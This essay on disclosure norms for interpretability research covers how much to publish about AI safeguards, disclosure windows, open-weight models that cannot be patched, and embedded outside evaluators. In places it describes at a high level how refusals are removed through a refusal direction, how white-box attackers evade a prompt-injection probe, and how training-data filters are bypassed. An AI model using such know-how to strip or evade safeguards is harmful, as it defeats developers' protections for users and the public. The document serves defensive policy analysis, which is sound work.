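Attackers can use a finding on the day it appears, while defenders need time to respond. Researchers affect the length of that gap by deciding what to publish, in how much detail and when. They can usually publish some of their work and withhold the rest. For example, a project on refusal might produce a general method, a result about one model, the exact components involved, a working program and an edited copy of the model, each of which the researchers could release separately.

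### What a project can release

| What researchers release | What attackers gain | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|
| A general method | An idea that they still have to adapt to a target | A tool for any model, including unreleased ones |
| A result about one model, such as how few components its refusals depend on | A reason to choose that model | Evidence for deciding whether to rely on the safeguard |
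| The location of the safeguard | A shorter search on that model and its close relatives | A place to monitor or retrain, mainly useful to the developer |
| Working code | An attack that takes little skill | A way to check the result and test repairs |
| A model without the safeguard | A finished product | Little that the code does not already provide |

Attackers gain more from each successive row of the table, while defenders gain less from the rows after code. The history of the refusal direction suggests that releasing code matters a great deal. The method for removing refusals had been public for more than a year when somebody released a program that automated it, and the monthly output of models without refusals then rose almost fourfold.

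*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a paper on research ethics, recommends releasing attack code when appropriate, because malicious hackers will always find time to rebuild an attack and defenders often will not. This is true of skilled attackers, but many of the people who used the automated program probably could not have written it, so withholding the code would have stopped them. Researchers could give the code to developers and other defenders without putting it online.

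Withholding a safeguard's location in a model gives little protection when the method and the model are both public. If finding the location takes only a set of paired prompts, anyone who has read the method can repeat the work in an afternoon. Withholding it helps only if finding it takes a lot of computing or expertise, or if outsiders cannot get the model. Most readers lose little when the location is left out, because they can judge how fragile the safeguard is from the success rate and a comparison with random components.

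### The debate of 2023

In 2023, AI safety researchers argued on online forums about whether to publish interpretability findings. They worried mainly that a better understanding of neural networks would help companies build more capable AI faster than it helped anyone make AI safe, and less that it would help attackers defeat safeguards.

One proposal was for researchers to decide case by case, comparing how much a piece of work advanced safety with how much it advanced capabilities. They would publish low-risk work widely and show the rest to a few trusted people first. The proposal included a warning that a few decisions would account for most of the consequences, so publishing five harmless papers would be weak evidence that a sixth, more important one was safe to publish.

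A second proposal was to close some of the work eventually. The reasoning was that any understanding deep enough to make AI safe would also speed up its development, so the field would have to become more private before it succeeded. Researchers in different organisations could still share results within a network whose members promised not to use them to advance capabilities. The proposal came with two caveats: the field was probably not yet close to such insights, and open research aimed directly at capabilities was a bigger problem.

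The standard example was a paper of December 2022 nicknamed Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3. It proposed a replacement for attention, the part of a transformer that compares every token with every other. For a text of $n$ tokens, the computing that attention needs grows in proportion to $n^2$, while the replacement's grows in proportion to

$$n \log n$$

At 100,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, the difference is about 6,000-fold. The H3 researchers said that an interpretability paper from Anthropic had inspired their design. People worried about publication took this as proof that the danger was real. Others replied that no such advance had yet reached a leading model, since most architecture changes stop helping as models grow.

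The proposal to show risky work to trusted people first suits research on safeguards even better than research on capabilities. A weakness in a hosted service stops being useful to attackers once the company repairs it, whereas an insight that speeds up AI development stays risky for as long as anyone could use it. After the repair, the researchers can publish everything. One argument against secrecy also applies to safeguards, which is that interpretability tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. Defenders lose those improvements if the tools stay private.

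Two of the arguments for publishing interpretability findings freely are weaker when applied to safeguards. Several people in the debate thought publishing was safe because interpretability was still too crude to improve AI. A refusal direction is also crude, and knowing it makes no model more capable, but it is enough to remove a model's refusals. Others argued that publishing must help safety on balance because so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities. That imbalance matters less for safeguards, because one person can remove the refusals from a popular model and share the result with everybody.

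### Telling developers first

Barez and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the harm that publishing a detailed analysis of a safety-critical behaviour could do, and sometimes to leave it unpublished. If the analysis shows how a deployed model fails, they recommend that researchers work with the developer to fix the problem before releasing the details. They advise developers to combine several independent kinds of safeguard and test them against adversaries who know exactly how the safeguards work. They also mention a less familiar risk, that capable models might themselves learn from published techniques how to encode information in ways that resist inspection.

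The advice to go to the developer first comes from computer security, where researchers report a flaw privately and agree on a publication date. *P2Patch* (2026), which presents a system that repairs software flaws automatically, followed this practice. Its tests produced working demonstrations that some official repairs were incomplete. The researchers told the eight affected projects about the nine gaps that were still open, and are withholding the demonstrations until each project ships a fix. They have published the type of weakness, the rule for deciding what counts as one, and the overall results. An interpretability paper could likewise report the kind of safeguard, the test and the success rate immediately, and release the location and code after the repair.

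The waiting period before publication is fairly settled. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* recommends telling the parties concerned 60 to 90 days before publication. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that evaluates AI systems, generally allows developers of publicly available systems no more than 60 days under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, unless both sides agree to an extension while the developer works on a fix. OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

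Transluce delays publication mainly for security vulnerabilities. To qualify, a flaw must be widely seen as undesirable, be able to give malicious actors meaningful help in the near term, and have a specific and feasible technical fix. For most weaknesses in a model's behaviour, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer, considering, for example, whether a fix is likely in time and whether public knowledge would help people choose safer products.

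A method for suppressing a hosted model's refusals could meet all three conditions if it worked for any request. The same finding about a model that people have already downloaded arguably fails the third, because nobody can patch the existing copies. Transluce makes an exception for such cases and may withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, especially when nobody can patch the system. Researchers must then estimate how much the details would help those actors, and such estimates usually do not exist for interpretability findings.

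Disclosure works best when the defender controls every copy of the safeguard. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to check whether someone has adapted a generator to produce child sexual abuse material, without generating any. The research team ask anyone who finds a way round the check to report it privately, and encourage publication once all current users have a patch. That condition is realistic for a detector that a limited number of organisations run, but for an open-weight model it would mean never publishing, because nobody can make sure that every copy is patched.

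### Copies that nobody can repair

In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence and found that the comparison between open AI models and open-source software fails for security in several ways. People often use this comparison to defend open models, arguing that flaws come to light sooner when many people can look. But nobody can read a model's weights and see what it will do, whereas programmers write software so that other people can read it. Models are also harder to repair. A software patch usually changes a few lines, while light repairs to a model, such as further fine-tuning, are unreliable and sometimes only hide the weakness better. Retraining the model is the dependable repair, but it is too expensive to do after every discovery.

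Even a perfect repair to a model would not stop people from misusing the old version. When a flaw in a program endangers the people who run it, they have a reason to install the patch. If 90 per cent do, only a tenth remain exposed. Zingg and colleagues point out that somebody who wants a model to answer dangerous requests has no reason to install the repaired version, and the people at risk may never have used the model. Even if 90 per cent of users switch, this attacker still has the old version and is as dangerous as before. Websites can stop hosting the old model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misuse, but determined people will find or keep a copy.

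Withholding the finding is then the only way left to slow attackers down, and it works only until somebody else makes the same discovery. If others rediscover a finding at a steady rate $\lambda$, the chance that it stays secret for a time $T$ is

$$P(\text{still secret}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

Suppose that rediscovering a finding takes two years on average (an invented figure). A finding about a hosted service then has a 92 per cent chance of staying secret for the 60 days the company takes to repair the service. A finding about an open-weight model that people use for two years has only a 37 per cent chance of staying secret for that whole period. Secrecy therefore suits hosted services much better, although it may still give an open model's developer some months to improve the next version.

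How much to tell the public also depends on who is at risk. Prompt injection harms the person whose model reads the planted instructions. A business that learns of the weakness can add a filter or keep the model away from untrusted text, so a warning is useful even when there is no fix for the model itself. If the weakness lets people remove refusals, most users have no use for the details. Developers deciding whether to release a similar model and officials deciding how to regulate it do need to know, and a success rate with a fair comparison gives them most of what they need.

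The best time to look for weaknesses in an open model's safeguards is before release, because a finding made a week later mostly helps attackers. Zingg and colleagues conclude that a developer should check an open model on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it. If an interpretability team finds a fragile refusal mechanism before release, the developer can still change the model or withhold the weights.

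### Safeguards whose design is public

Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. A developer whose safeguard meets this standard can publish the design freely. One way to test it is to give two groups of attackers the same budget, explain the design to one group only, and compare their success rates:

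$$G = S_{\text{design known}} - S_{\text{design unknown}}$$

If $G$ is close to zero, publishing the design does little harm.

Keyed watermarks come fairly close to the standard. Anthropic could explain how Claude's text watermark chooses between words because a reader without the key still cannot detect the pattern. If the key leaked, the company could use a new one for later texts. A thorough rewrite removes the mark whether or not the attacker knows the design, so $G$ can be small even when the mark is easy to remove. The 2024 removal contest showed that $G$ is clearly above zero for some image watermarks. The principle also doesn't help if the user can turn the watermark off, a problem that *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) raises about models people run themselves.

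Everything that makes a model with downloadable weights refuse a request is in the file the attacker already has, with no separate secret key. Withholding a paper about the refusal mechanism keeps back an explanation that others can work out from the same file. A developer can replace a leaked key, but not the refusal mechanism in copies already in circulation.

A hosted model's secret weights work somewhat like a key, but a poor one, because changing them requires retraining that takes a lot of compute, and a closely related open model may reveal much of what they contain. A separate probe is better in this respect because a company can retrain it with little compute. In the prompt-injection test described earlier, a probe caught every ordinary attack, but a white-box attacker got just over half of the attacks past it. That attacker had more than the probe's design, since they could also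 read its scores and the model's activations. The result is therefore a worst case for a company that publishes how its probe works but keeps the probe's weights secret.

Barez and colleagues recommend that developers test safeguards on the assumption that adversaries know them fully. This assumption is accurate for open-weight models. It is pessimistic for hosted services, but a safeguard that passes such a test will still work if its details leak.

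Filtering the training data keeps working after the weights are public, even against attackers who know what the developer left out. But Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that people who know how the filter works can write harmful material that gets past it and into the training data. It is therefore safer for a developer to disclose what the filter was meant to remove than how it recognises that material.

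### What companies keep back

Companies cite both security and commercial reasons for withholding information about their safeguards. Stable Diffusion's developers wrote in its model card, the public description released with the model, that they had hidden the filter's list of blocked concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies to a particular omission. The difference matters because a company might reasonably tell no outsider which features its monitor watches, but it could safely share commercial secrets with a regulator.

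### Inside access for evaluators

A developer can show its evidence to trusted outsiders, who then publish their conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

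OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
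| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | Findings appear after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of internal alignment tests | Redaction of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some |

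Only Goodfire's assessment is mainly about interpretability, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. The other assessments are mostly about what models might do on their own rather than what attackers might do to their safeguards. Still, similar arrangements would suit findings about safeguards. An evaluator could confirm that a monitor depends on a handful of features and tell the company which ones, while the public would learn only that the monitor is fragile.

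Outside evaluators have narrower access than many people expected. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks and writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx criticises the narrow scopes, the limits on talking to staff and the lack of access to internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

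Redaction is the larger problem for readers. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo Research to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Transluce will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside management will see the material withheld from the public. Apollo Research, Transluce and METR can all say when redactions affected their conclusions or the public's ability to assess them.

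METR has already had to use this right. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is the worry from the 2023 debate, and it has little to do with attackers. In September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evidence about risk should be public because nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement.

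Cotra's objection is strongest when the withheld evidence would have let other researchers check the method. It is weaker when the evaluators withhold only a safeguard's location within the model, which may help an attacker considerably but adds little to a reader's understanding. Evaluators could label each redaction with its reason (misuse, competition or privacy) and a date for reviewing it. They could then publish the location of a safeguard that the company has since repaired.
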